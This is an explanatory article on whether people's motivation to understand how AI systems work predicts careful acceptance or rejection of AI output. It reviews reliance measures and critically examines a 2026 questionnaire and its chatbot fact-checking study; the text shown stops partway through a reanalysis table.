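# Motivation to understand how AI systems reach their answers, and whether it predicts careful use of AI output

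## Wanting to understand, checking and relying

Motivation to understand AI is a person's tendency to try to learn how an AI system produces its answers and why it makes a given recommendation. Psychologists are interested in it because chatbots write fluent answers that are sometimes wrong, and users may accept the errors. People who want to know how the system works might be better at catching those errors. This needs evidence, because a person can be curious about a system without checking its output, and vice versa.

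A tenant asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord must give before raising the rent. The chatbot answers sixty days and names a statute. She could ask how the system reached that answer, including whether it searched for the law or composed the answer from patterns in its training text, and whether it took her city into account. She could read the statute or phone a tenants' advice line to check whether the answer is correct. Or she could write to the landlord and cite sixty days without doing either.

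None of these requires the others. She may spend an evening reading about language models and never open the statute. She may open the statute with no interest in the model, just as she would check a neighbour's tip. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* that such checking, which researchers call verification, can become a habit that takes little thought. She may also send the letter without asking or checking anything, which does no harm if the figure is right.

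Reliance means acting on or adopting what an AI system recommends, as the tenant would by sending the letter. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue that measures of trust cannot stand in for measures of reliance. The tenant may distrust chatbots and still send the letter because she has to reply tonight. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons people rely on a system, and note that reliance does not rise linearly with trust. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a survey answer such as "I am sceptical of AI" what that person does with a wrong answer.

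### Epistemic motivation and need for cognition

Psychologists had broader concepts for this kind of wish well before chatbots existed. One is epistemic motivation, the willingness to spend mental effort on forming accurate, well-informed beliefs. *Motivated information processing in group judgement and decision making* (2008) sets out a theory of group decisions in which epistemic motivation drives how much new information people seek, attend to, encode and retrieve, while a separate social motivation drives which kind of information they take in.

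Epistemic motivation varies between people and can shift with circumstances. *The role of epistemic motivation in individuals' response to decision complexity* (2013) reports experiments on both kinds of variation. Some used the need for cognitive closure, a lasting disposition that is roughly a wish for a firm answer soon, and others changed which values participants had in mind. In both kinds of experiment, complex information made people low in epistemic motivation less comfortable with their decision and less likely to act on it. The effect was weaker or even reversed in people high in epistemic motivation.

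John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced need for cognition in 1982 as "the tendency for an individual to engage in and enjoy thinking". The Wabash National Study's *The Need for Cognition Scale* quotes this definition and includes the questionnaire. The original had 34 statements. The 1984 version has 18, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", and respondents rate each from −4 to +4. Half of the statements are reverse-scored, so totals run from −72 to 72. Because need for cognition involves enjoyment, someone who works through a tax guide out of duty but hates it shows epistemic motivation without much need for cognition. Even so, researchers often treat need for cognition as one form of epistemic motivation, as in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*.

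A wish to understand AI is narrower than need for cognition or epistemic motivation because it concerns only one kind of machine. Lau and colleagues describe it as a drive to find out how developers train generative models, where the models' information comes from and what kinds of task they tend to fail at. The need for cognition questionnaire has one reverse-scored statement close to this, which ends "I don't care how or why it works", but it could apply to any machine. A person can love chess problems and have no curiosity about chatbots. Strong epistemic motivation may even lead people away from AI. A tenant who badly wants a correct belief about rent law would probably do best to ignore the model and read the statute.

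Lau and colleagues call understanding the system foundational. They argue that people who know how models work are more inclined to scrutinise answers and compare sources, and are better able to judge whether an answer is plausible. This argument is still theoretical, but it can be tested because their questionnaire, the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, has separate scores for motivation and verification.

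### Surface cues and close reading

Lau and colleagues connect motivation with acceptance using the heuristic-systematic model, which comes from research on persuasion. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, distinguished systematic processing, in which people judge a message by working through its arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule to an easily noticed cue. Examples of such rules are "experts are usually right" and "I tend to agree with people I like."

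In her first experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator argued for an unpopular position, for example that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night. He gave either six arguments or two, and he came across as likable or unlikable by praising or insulting undergraduates. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, so their opinions had consequences. Their opinions shifted by about 3 points on a 15-point scale after six arguments and about 1.3 after two, while his likability made no reliable difference. The other students expected to discuss a different topic. Their opinions shifted by 2.59 points when he was likable and 1.18 when he was unlikable, and the number of arguments made no reliable difference.

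The results follow the pattern Chaiken predicted, but when she tested directly whether the two groups of students responded differently, the result fell short of significance. In her second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, the difference was significant. When the topic had little personal relevance, one argument from a likable speaker moved opinion by 4.68 points, and five arguments from an unlikable speaker moved it by 2.18. When the topic was relevant, the five arguments moved opinion slightly more than the one did (3.73 points against 2.78), though that difference on its own was too small to be reliable.

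Chaiken later added ability to the theory. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) presents a version in which people are unlikely to examine content closely unless they are both motivated and able to. Ability includes having enough knowledge and time. In this model, people also make an effort only while they are less confident in a judgment than they want to be. Anything that lowers their confidence or raises the level they want therefore leads to more effort.

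Lau and colleagues extend Chaiken's work to chatbots by treating fluent language, an authoritative tone and a credible-looking interface as cues. Her experiments did not test fluency, so this extension is a reasonable guess, but it fits the stopping rule well. A smooth paragraph that names a statute may give the tenant all the confidence she wanted before she has examined anything. Wanting to understand the system could make her require more confidence before she stops checking, and understanding it could reduce the confidence she gets from good prose. For example, she might trust fluent text less if she knew about the case Ibrahim and colleagues cite, in which lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up.

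Motivation may not help her much, however. Lau and colleagues stress that users cannot inspect the premises and steps behind an AI answer as they can with a written argument, so a determined tenant may find little to examine on the screen. Effort can also be biased. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe people who think hard to defend a view they already hold, usually while believing they are open-minded. A tenant who hopes that sixty days is right can research the question all evening and notice only what supports it.

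### Careful use as four outcomes

Chaiken warned that simple rules lead people to accept conclusions they would have rejected on inspection, and to reject ones they would have accepted. "Never believe a chatbot" and "the chatbot knows best" are both simple rules, so a measure of careful use has to count both accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. There are four possible outcomes, because the AI's answer is right or wrong and the user accepts or rejects it.

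| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Researchers can measure careful use by counting instances of appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives four users 20 answers, 15 of them right and 5 wrong.

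| User | Right answers accepted (of 15) | Wrong answers accepted (of 5) | Total accepted | Appropriate decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 15 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Discriminates, with some mistakes | 14 | 2 | 16 | 17 |
| Rejects four answers at random | 12 | 4 | 16 | 13 |

The user who rejects everything never overrelies. A study that counted only accepted errors would rank her as the most careful of the four, although she has thrown away fifteen right answers. (The figures for the random user are what chance would give on average.)

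Now suppose that 15 of 20 answers are correct, and that a group of people accepts all 20 before a course on AI and 16 afterwards. If the course taught them to tell good answers from bad ones, their appropriate decisions rise from 15 to 17. If it only made them wary, they reject four answers more or less at random, and their appropriate decisions fall to 13. Acceptance falls to 80% and the number of accepted errors goes down in both cases, so neither change alone is evidence of care. The two cases can be told apart by measuring acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. People who discriminate accept 93% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while people who are merely wary accept 80% of each.

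The total of appropriate decisions can also mislead, because it depends on how good the AI is. If the chatbot had been right 19 times out of 20, the user who accepts everything would have scored 19 without using any judgment. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to accuracy as a measure, though 16 of their 22 studies report it. Thirteen of the studies count overreliance but only eight count underreliance, so the harm from excessive caution often goes unmeasured.

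It is also hard to tell whether a user who agrees with the AI has relied on it. If the tenant already believed that the notice period was sixty days, the chatbot's answer changed nothing. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies had participants decide alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. Ten of them score only the cases in which the advice could make a difference. They measure how often participants corrected an initial error after receiving right advice, and how often they kept an initially right answer after receiving wrong advice.

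Nearly all of this work uses tasks with a fixed correct answer, such as classifying birds or predicting incomes. A chatbot's reply can be partly right, such as when it is right about the law but wrong about the city, and someone then has to decide whether to count it as correct.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, acceptance comes in degrees. Researchers who study advice have a standard procedure for this, the judge-advisor system, in which a "judge" makes an estimate, receives another estimate from a person, a group or an algorithm, and then gives a final one. The most common measure of how far the judge moved, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), is the weight of advice:

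weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Say the tenant guesses that flats like hers rent for $1,400 a month. The chatbot estimates $1,800, and she settles on $1,500. Her weight of advice is (1,500 − 1,400) ÷ (1,800 − 1,400) = 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way toward the chatbot's estimate. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it. If the chatbot had also answered $1,400, the denominator would be zero and the measure would be undefined.

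The formula doesn't include the actual rent, so the tenant's score is 0.25 whether or not the chatbot's estimate was good. She would have done better to ignore the chatbot if such flats rent for $1,420, but to move much closer to its estimate if they rent for $1,780. A low score also isn't evidence of a particular suspicion of machines, because Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people tend to give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's.

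A group's average weight of advice can hide differences between its members. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several studies of advice taking and found three clusters: people who declined the advice, people who adopted it whole and people who compromised. A group average of 0.5 might therefore mean that everyone compromised, or that half the people ignored the chatbot and the other half copied it. Himmelstein also reports that people discounted advice very close to or very far from their first estimate, so two groups can differ in weight of advice simply because their first guesses differed.

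Researchers can test two questions about motivation if they count right and wrong advice separately. The first is whether people who want to understand AI use it more carefully than people who do not. Researchers can measure this motivation and compare it with people's decisions, but a correlation would not show that the motivation caused the care. The second is whether gaining understanding, for example by reading a model's reasoning or taking a lesson on how chatbots work, changes what people accept. Testing this requires an experiment in which only some people receive the explanation or lesson.

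## A questionnaire that separates motivation from verification

To compare motivation with people's decisions, researchers need a motivation score that does not include checking. The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale provides one. Lau and colleagues published it in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in May 2026, after six studies with 1,341 participants in total. The scale has 13 statements in three subscales, or groups of statements scored together: verification, motivation to understand AI, and reflection on responsible AI. The first five studies, which were used to build the scale and compare it with other questionnaires, did not involve a chatbot. Participants rated statements about "AI" in general, so nearly all of the data are self-reported.

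Lau and colleagues include curiosity about AI models in their measure of critical thinking, though it is not an obvious fit, because they expect knowledge of how models work to improve how people check AI output. They doubt that people learn much of this just by using AI a lot. Models are opaque and change quickly, so users have to seek out the knowledge, and some are more willing to do so than others.

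The scale does not measure the knowledge that is supposed to connect motivation with checking. This matters because people can try to understand a system and fail. The tenant from the earlier example might ask the chatbot how it works and believe a wrong answer.

### From 90 statements to 27

Lau and colleagues began with five proposed dimensions: verification, motivation, reflection, scepticism and openness. They included the last two so as not to miss anything, and wrote 18 statements for each dimension. They adapted most of the statements from three older questionnaires on critical thinking in general. For example, an item in the Critical Thinking Disposition Scale about checking a source's credibility before making a judgement became one about checking the sources of AI-generated information. The motivation statements came mainly from the Critical Thinking Motivational Scale. Its item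 "I like to learn things that will improve my way of thinking" became a statement about wanting to learn how AI works to judge its outputs better.

Three of the senior authors then chose 30 of the 90 statements, about six per dimension. Over four rounds, 24 students and recent graduates in Singapore sorted the statements into the five dimensions. A statement passed if at least 72% of the judges put it in the intended dimension and if that share was at least 51 percentage points higher than the share for the most popular wrong dimension. For example, if four of five judges sort a statement correctly, it passes with 80% agreement and a lead of 60 points (80% − 20%). If three sort it correctly and the other two choose the same wrong dimension, it fails with 60% agreement and a lead of 20 points.

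Sixteen of the 30 statements failed in the first round, seven in the second and five in the third. During this process, statements were reworded and descriptions of the dimensions were added to the survey. Three statements failed in the last round, which had five judges, and deleting them left 27.

So readers who can see the headings can tell statements about understanding AI from statements about checking it. This difference in wording doesn't show whether the same people agree with both kinds.

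### Factor analysis

Factor analysis addresses that question using the correlations between answers to different statements. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of answers are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation they have in common. The 27 statements form 351 pairs, each with its own correlation. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that would produce roughly these correlations. A statement's loading on a factor is the strength of the link between them.

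The expected correlation between two statements on the same factor is the product of their loadings. For statements on different factors, that product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors. In the final scale, the statements about how AI creates its answers and why AI makes certain recommendations load on motivation at .79 and .81, so their expected correlation is .79 × .81 = .64. A statement about making sure that AI content is correct and clear loads on verification at .79. The two factors correlated at .62, so the expected correlation between this statement and the one about how AI creates its answers is about .79 × .79 × .62 = .39. The gap between .64 and .39 is the reason for treating motivation and verification as separate factors. If the factors correlated at 1, the gap would almost disappear and one factor would be enough.

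These figures come from Study 2, in which 270 US adults, recruited online through Prolific, rated all 27 statements. A comparison with random data suggested keeping four factors, but the fourth explained only 4% of the variation and had two statements, both with weak loadings. Lau and colleagues therefore kept three. They also cite the Bayesian Information Criterion, a measure of fit for which lower is better, but the values they print (.973 for three factors and .958 for four) favour four. The values may be misprinted, and three factors did fit well in two later samples.

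The researchers next removed statements that had weak loadings or loaded on two factors, which left 17. They then removed four more by hand. Two of these, about staying sceptical and about whether information is up to date, still loaded on more than one factor. The other two, about bias and about looking at things in more than one way, had grouped with statements written for other dimensions. Neither scepticism nor openness remained as a separate factor. The remaining 13 statements formed three factors that together explained 60% of the variation.

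### The motivation and verification items

The table gives shortened versions of the nine statements in these two subscales, with their loadings in Study 2. The other four statements, which measure reflection, concern AI's effects on the environment, ethics and society, and who benefits or gets hurt.

| Subscale | What the respondent agrees with | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Trying to understand how AI creates its answers | .79 |
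| Motivation | Sometimes wanting to learn how AI works, to judge its answers better | .76 |
| Motivation | Trying to understand why AI makes certain recommendations | .81 |
| Motivation | Trying to understand why AI gives different answers | .78 |
| Verification | Often looking at the sources of AI content before relying on it | .71 |
| Verification | Sometimes checking other sources or expert opinions | .71 |
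| Verification | Trying to check whether AI content is reliable | .93 |
| Verification | Thinking it important to check accuracy | .63 |
| Verification | Often checking that AI content is correct and clear | .79 |

The verification statements are about whether an answer is right, while the motivation statements are about where it came from. The motivation subscale is narrower than the concept it is meant to measure, which also includes how models are trained and where they fail. The 27-statement version had one statement on how training affects reliability and another on keeping up with what AI can and cannot do, but the statistical trimming removed both. The four remaining motivation statements are mostly about particular answers, and a user who had only asked the chatbot to explain its answers could honestly agree with them.

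Four of the original 18 motivation statements began with "I enjoy", and none of them are among the final 27 statements. The score therefore reflects how much people try to understand AI systems more than how much they enjoy it, which makes it closer to epistemic motivation than to need for cognition.

Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5. A subscale score is the average of its items, and the total is the average of the three subscale scores. If the tenant scores 5 on verification, 1 on motivation and 3 on reflection, her total is 3. A neighbour who is curious about chatbots but never checks their answers gets the same total if he scores 1 on verification, 5 on motivation and 3 on reflection. A finding about the total score therefore may not hold for motivation alone.

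### Related but distinct

A structure found in one sample may partly reflect chance, so in Study 3 Lau and colleagues gave the 13 items to 376 other US adults. They ran a confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers state in advance which item belongs to which factor and test how well that model reproduces the correlations between items. The three-factor model fitted well, both in this sample and in Study 4, with 290 US adults who all used AI.

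Motivation and verification correlated at .62 in Study 2 and .48 in Study 3, which means they shared 38% and 23% of their variation. The motivation factor explained much more of the variation in its own four items, an average of 77% in Study 3. This is good evidence that motivation and verification are different things, at least as people describe themselves. The two tend to go together, but many people must be high on one and middling or low on the other.

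Lau and colleagues also propose a common factor, critical thinking in AI use, above the three subscales. In Study 3 its loadings were .73 on verification, .66 on motivation and .68 on reflection. The common factor accounts for 44% of the variation in motivation (.66 squared), so more than half is specific to motivation. The good fit of this model is not separate evidence that a general trait exists, because its three loadings restate the three correlations between the subscales. For example, multiplying .73 by .66 gives .48, the correlation between verification and motivation. Lau and colleagues note that its fit had to be identical to that of the model without a common factor.

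Cronbach's alpha measures one kind of reliability, which is how well the items in a subscale agree with one another on a single occasion. For motivation it was .90 in Study 3 and .91 in Study 4, and the values for verification were almost the same. High agreement is easier to reach when items are similar, and three of the four motivation items begin "I try to understand".

Stability over time was lower. In Study 5, 92 university students in Singapore answered the questionnaire twice, one week apart, and another group of 122 people answered it two weeks apart. The stability of motivation was .63 in both groups, while that of verification was .75 over one week and .66 over two. For the single item about how AI creates its answers, it was .44 in each group. Lau and colleagues conclude that the scale measures a fairly stable difference between people, though .63 is only moderate by the benchmarks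 they cite.

The one-week and two-week figures are the same, whereas a gradual drift in motivation should have made the two-week figure lower. It therefore seems more likely that answers vary from day to day, perhaps with mood or a recent annoyance with a chatbot, although the two figures come from different groups of people. Either kind of variation weakens any link between motivation scores and behaviour. With a stability of .63, a true correlation of .30 between lasting motivation and some behaviour would show up as about .30 × √.63 = .24.

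### What motivation goes with

Studies 3 and 4 included short personality questionnaires. Study 4 also asked about people's usual moods and how often they used AI.

| | Motivation | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, Study 3 | .21 | .11 (not reliable) |
| Extraversion, Study 4 | .22 | .14 |
| Openness to experience, Study 3 | .14 | .13 |
| Openness to experience, Study 4 | .19 | .19 |
| Positive mood, Study 4 | .31 | .21 |
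| Frequency of AI use, Study 4 | .26 | .23 |

The motivated respondents in these samples tended to be sociable and cheerful and to use AI often. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism were nearly unrelated to motivation. All of the links were modest. The strongest was with positive mood, which shared less than 10% of its variation with motivation.

Lau and colleagues had expected openness to matter but not extraversion. They suggest afterwards that outgoing people find it easier to ask experts how AI works. They had also expected bad moods to go with closer scrutiny, because earlier research links negative mood to careful processing. Only reflection fitted that prediction, correlating at .22 with negative mood in Study 4.

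The link with frequency of use could run in either direction. People who use chatbots daily have more occasions to wonder about them, and people who find them interesting probably use them more. Either way, motivated people are likely to see more AI answers than other people do, and so more wrong ones. Motivation doesn't seem to be a form of distrust. The total score correlated only weakly with positive attitudes to AI, negatively in Study 3 (−.13) and positively in Study 4 (.14, not reliable).

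Motivation and verification have similar links to the traits and habits in the table, so the case for separating them depends on the factor analysis. Reflection is easier to distinguish because it was linked to negative mood and had no reliable link with how often people used AI.

### Objections to the scale

One of the four motivation items overlaps with verification. Respondents who agree with it say that they want to learn how AI works so that they can judge its answers better. Someone who finds language models fascinating but has no wish to judge their answers should disagree. This overlap probably raises the correlation between motivation and verification somewhat, and it could do the same for any correlation between motivation and accuracy. The effect is limited, because the item makes up a quarter of the motivation score and had no notable loading on the verification factor. Rerunning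 the analysis without the item would show whether the results hold.

All 13 items are also phrased so that agreement counts as more critical thinking. Some people agree with statements more readily than others, and this alone would make the three subscales correlate. Many questionnaires, including the need for cognition scale, counter this with reverse-scored items. Study 3 suggests that the problem is not severe. Its participants also rated their agreement with statements about dependence on AI, such as feeling an urge to use it unnecessarily. If a tendency to agree were driving the scores, the two scales should have correlated positively, but their correlation was −.01. In Study 4 it was .19, so some effect remains possible.

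People may also describe themselves as more curious or careful than they are. To test for this, Lau and colleagues included a 13-item measure of social desirability in Study 4. Its true-or-false statements are flattering but rarely true, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone". The correlation between this measure and the questionnaire's total score was .01, and they conclude that a wish to look thoughtful is unlikely to have inflated the scores.

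This is weaker reassurance than it seems. The paper cites *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2022) in support, but that article reports growing doubt about whether such scales measure biased answering at all, as opposed to real traits. A person could also exaggerate an interest in AI without claiming to be unusually virtuous. And the measure cannot detect honest mistakes, as when a user believes he tries to understand AI because he once watched a video about it. A task with right and wrong answers, like the one added in Study 6, better addresses worries about self-report.

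Another problem is the scale's overlap with older measures. In Study 3, the total score correlated at .70 with the Critical Thinking Disposition Scale, which is not about AI. Lau and colleagues take this as a sign that their scale measures what it should. The correlation does show that the scale is about critical thinking, but it also raises doubts about how much of the scale is new. A correlation of .70 means 49% shared variation, and the proposed common factor explains on average only 48% of the variation in the scale's own three subscales. The scale is therefore about as closely tied to the older questionnaire as to its own parts. Some of this overlap must come from the wording, because Lau and colleagues adapted many of their items from that questionnaire. Most of the motivation items come from elsewhere, so the objection probably applies less to them, but the paper reports this correlation,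 and the .36 correlation with need for cognition, only for the total score.

Study 3 also included one performance test, a four-item version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For example, if a farmer has 15 sheep and all but 8 die, eight are left, but many people want to say seven. The researchers predicted that people who scored higher on their scale would do better. Instead, each extra point on the scale went with 0.16 fewer correct answers, a difference too small to be reliable.

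Lau and colleagues reply that the test mostly reflects intelligence, skill with numbers and having seen the questions before, noting that 83% of participants solved at least two of the four problems. Familiarity may well have made the results less clear. Skill with numbers is a less convincing explanation, since the sheep problem takes almost no arithmetic. Nor were all the problems easy, as only 35% of participants saw that a hole contains no dirt. The explanation also came after a failed prediction. Still, the test has nothing to do with AI, and a person can want to know how chatbots work and be bad at riddles. The result is mainly evidence against treating the total score as a measure of careful thinking in general.

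The most important gap for the theory is that none of the studies measured AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, and skill in using and judging them. The authors list this among their limitations. Without such a measure, nobody can say whether people with high motivation scores know more about AI than others do. If motivated people turned out to use AI more carefully, the reason could be their knowledge, their effort on the day or a general habit of care. The authors recommend that future studies test AI literacy and check whether their scale predicts anything beyond what the literacy test predicts.

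### Questionnaires that leave motivation out

*Exploring Human–AI Distributed Critical Thinking (HADCT)* (Cong-Lem, 2025) defines careful AI use differently. It presents the CrTAI, a nine-item scale for students who use generative AI in their learning. The scale has three parts: analytical reasoning, source verification and metacognitive self-regulation, which means monitoring one's own thinking. For example, students rate whether they ask themselves if a conclusion is really their own or came from the AI. No item concerns how the AI works, although the survey also had students rate their own knowledge of AI as background information.

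Leaving motivation out implies that a student can think critically about AI output without any interest in the system. That is defensible, as the tenant who goes straight to the statute shows, but a study that uses only the CrTAI cannot test whether such interest helps. The scale's three parts are also hard to tell apart. Among 100 English majors at a Vietnamese university, mostly first-year students, they correlated at .81 to .83, which means that any two parts shared about two-thirds of their variation. Motivation and verification shared 23% in Lau's Study 3. One small sample is not conclusive, but checking AI output may be easier to separate from wanting to understand AI than from reasoning well about the output.

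Some questionnaires measure people's understanding of AI rather than their motivation to understand it. *L2 writers' critical AI literacy in AI-assisted academic writing* describes a 25-item scale for students writing in a second language, tested on 420 of them. One of its five factors is awareness and understanding of AI, and another is critical evaluation of AI outputs. An engineer who knows how language models work but has lost interest in them should score high on awareness on this scale and low on motivation on Lau's. A curious beginner should show the opposite pattern. To find out whether knowledge or curiosity protects people from wrong answers, researchers would need both scores from the same people.

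*Why Johnny Can't Think* (2026) includes "need for understanding" among the habits it measures in students who use generative AI, but it uses the term to mean wanting the material of a science or engineering course to make sense. A student could score high on this without wanting to know how the chatbot reaches its answers.

The wish to understand an AI system can also be momentary. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) proposes a Curiosity Checklist for people to fill in whenever they ask an AI system for an explanation. They tick what they want to know, such as what the AI just did or why it did not make some other decision. The checklist treats curiosity as a response to a particular event, whereas Lau's subscale treats it as a lasting tendency. The moderate stability of the motivation scores suggests that curiosity is partly both, and that a surprising answer might make a usually incurious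 user want to know more.

A questionnaire can also cover what people did instead of their motives. *Measuring Undergraduate Students' Reliance on Generative AI during Problem-Solving*, by Hou, Zhu and colleagues, presents one for students to answer after finishing a task with AI. Its four parts cover reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. Thoughtless use includes pasting AI output into a solution without major changes. The researchers compared the answers of high-scoring groups with their chat histories, which gives the self-reports some support from behaviour.

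Reflective and thoughtless use were both higher when students built a 3D maze than when they drafted a policy, so the two are evidently not opposite ends of one scale. The same students may also handle AI output differently from one task to the next. A general statement such as "I often check AI content" averages over these differences. To find out whether motivated people are more careful, researchers have to give them a particular task and record which AI output they accept.

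## Motivation scores and accuracy in a chatbot fact-checking task

In their sixth study, Lau and colleagues had participants judge 12 statements from a chatbot, write for five minutes about responsible AI, and then fill in the 13-item questionnaire. Those with higher motivation scores judged the statements slightly more accurately, but much of that advantage is probably because motivated people also tend to score high on verification. Nearly all of the advantage comes from statements that participants could not check with the links on the screen.

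The researchers recruited 200 adults online and analysed data from 191 of them, after excluding nine for ignoring instructions, incomplete answers or extreme completion times. They observed participants' judgments about the statements directly, but relied on participants' own accounts afterwards of how much they had checked and how.

### The twelve statements

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the survey page. Participants pressed a button to request a statement "supported by a verifiable source", and the chatbot showed one of 12 statements that the researchers had fixed in advance. Six were true, such as the claim that sharks are older than trees, and six were false. The false statements included a claim that George Mallory reached the summit of Everest in 1922 and praise for the work of Dr Karen Schreiber, an invented Nobel laureate in physics. Participants marked each statement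 "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Unsure". The chatbot acknowledged each answer neutrally and never revealed whether it was right.

The source links varied in quality, as they do in real chatbot answers. Every participant saw the following mix:

| Source link | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a relevant page | 3 | 3 |
| Opens an irrelevant page | 1 | 1 |
| Fails to load | 1 | 1 |
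| Missing | 1 | 1 |

The researchers shuffled which links went with which statements for each participant, so no statement was always easy to check. Some relevant pages settled the question only indirectly. The page for the invented laureate, judging by its address, was a Danish arthritis site's entry on a Dr Karen Schreiber, and readers had to infer that she was not a Nobel-winning physicist.

According to the instructions, participants could open the links and did "NOT require any other AI tools or search engines". This did not forbid a web search, but participants who didn't search because of this wording had nothing useful to read for half of the statements. They could only rely on memory, guess or answer "Unsure".

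Accuracy was the percentage of the 12 statements that a participant judged correctly, so each statement was worth 8.3 percentage points. "Unsure" never counted as correct. If two people know nothing about the statements and check none of them, the one who answers "unsure" every time scores 0%, while the one who guesses every time scores 50% on average. In ordinary life, the first person is being more careful. If the tenant from the earlier example cannot confirm that the notice period is sixty days, "I'm not sure" is the right conclusion.

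The even split between true and false statements is a strength, because a person who accepts everything or rejects everything scores only 50%. However, Lau and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for true and false statements, so it is unclear whether the more accurate participants accepted fewer falsehoods, rejected fewer truths or both.

### Results for motivation and verification

The paper's main text focuses on the total score, which averages verification, motivation and reflection. Each additional point on the total was associated with an increase of 6.91 percentage points in accuracy. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of ways to measure competent AI use, Verí (2026) singles out the scale because this task links a self-reported score to judgments about specific claims. He too reports only the total-score result, which could be due to verification alone.

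The supplementary material has the results for each subscale. Each slope below is the average difference in an outcome between people one point apart on a subscale that runs from 1 to 5. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least that far from zero if the subscale and the outcome were unrelated.

| Outcome | Motivation: slope (p) | Verification: slope (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 12 statements, in percentage points | 3.76 (.010) | 6.56 (below .001) |
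| Accuracy on the 6 without usable evidence | 6.63 (below .001) | 8.43 (below .001) |
| Accuracy on the 6 with a relevant source | 0.89 (.594) | 4.69 (.014) |
| "Unsure" answers on the 6 with a relevant source | −1.88 (.196) | −2.35 (.161) |
| Reported amount of checking, 0 to 4 | 0.18 (.080) | 0.32 (.006) |
| Number of checking methods, 0 to 4 | 0.03 (.526) | 0.18 (below .001) |
| Own rating of depth of reflection, 0 to 100 | 5.11 (below .001) | 4.00 (.009) |
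| GPT-4o's rating of depth of reflection, 0 to 4 | 0.05 (.400) | 0.13 (.056) |

A slope of 3.76 points equals a little less than half a statement, so someone at the top of the motivation scale would be expected to judge nearly two more statements correctly than someone at the bottom. This difference is not trivial, but motivation scores account for only 3% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 8% for verification scores.

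Almost nine-tenths of motivation's link with accuracy comes from statements without usable evidence. Half of the statements had a relevant source and half did not, so the overall slope is the average of the slopes for the two groups: (0.89 + 6.63) ÷ 2 = 3.76. Lau and colleagues did not test the 5.74-point gap between these slopes, but their figures imply that it is about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical amount an estimate would vary from sample to sample. A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance. For verification, the gap is smaller, at 3.74 points or about 1.6 standard errors, and could easily be chance.

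This pattern fits poorly with the theory that interest in the system leads people to scrutinise its answers. When the evidence was one click away, participants with high motivation scores were no more accurate than the rest. They reported slightly more checking, but the difference was too small to be reliable, and they did not report using a wider range of methods. Verification scores predicted accuracy, the amount of checking and the range of methods.

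The writing task gives a reason to be cautious about the self-reports. Participants with high motivation scores rated their own reflection as deeper, but their texts did not get reliably higher marks from GPT-4o, which scored them against a written rubric. The marks carried some information, since they agreed well with those from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and the questionnaire's reflection subscale predicted them. However, the rubric rewarded ethical and social points, which someone curious about how language models work may have little to say about. Even so, people who think of themselves as curious about AI may also think well of their own reasoning. If so, their reports of how much they checked deserve less weight than their accuracy.

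### Motivation's separate contribution

Motivation and verification scores are positively correlated, so some of the 3.76-point slope could reflect differences in verification. Researchers usually check this by putting both subscales into one regression, which estimates how accuracy differs with motivation among people with the same verification score, but Lau and colleagues tested each subscale alone.

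Their published figures allow a rough estimate of the missing result. The estimate that follows is not in the paper, and it rests on an assumption about how strongly the two subscales correlated in this sample. The first step is to turn each slope into a correlation with accuracy. Lau and colleagues print a t-value for each slope, which is the slope divided by its standard error, and with 191 participants

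r = t ÷ √(t² + 189)

Motivation has a t-value of 2.62, so r = 2.62 ÷ √(6.86 + 189) = .187. Verification has a t-value of 4.05, which gives r = .283.

The second step removes the part of motivation's correlation that runs through verification. If the two subscales correlate at .5, motivation's separate slope is

(.187 − .283 × .5) ÷ (1 − .5²) = .046 ÷ .75 = .06

This slope is standardised, so when two people have equal verification scores and differ by one standard deviation in motivation, their expected accuracy differs by .06 standard deviations. In the original units, the slope falls from 3.76 percentage points to about 1.2, or a seventh of a statement.

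For the six statements without usable evidence, the same steps start from correlations of .250 for motivation and .275 for verification. The table gives the results for three assumed correlations between the subscales.

| Assumed correlation | All statements: motivation | All statements: verification | No usable evidence: motivation | No usable evidence: verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .4 | .09 | .25 | .17 | .21 |
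| .5 | .06 | .25 | .15 | .20 |
| .6 | .03 | .27 | .13 | .20 |

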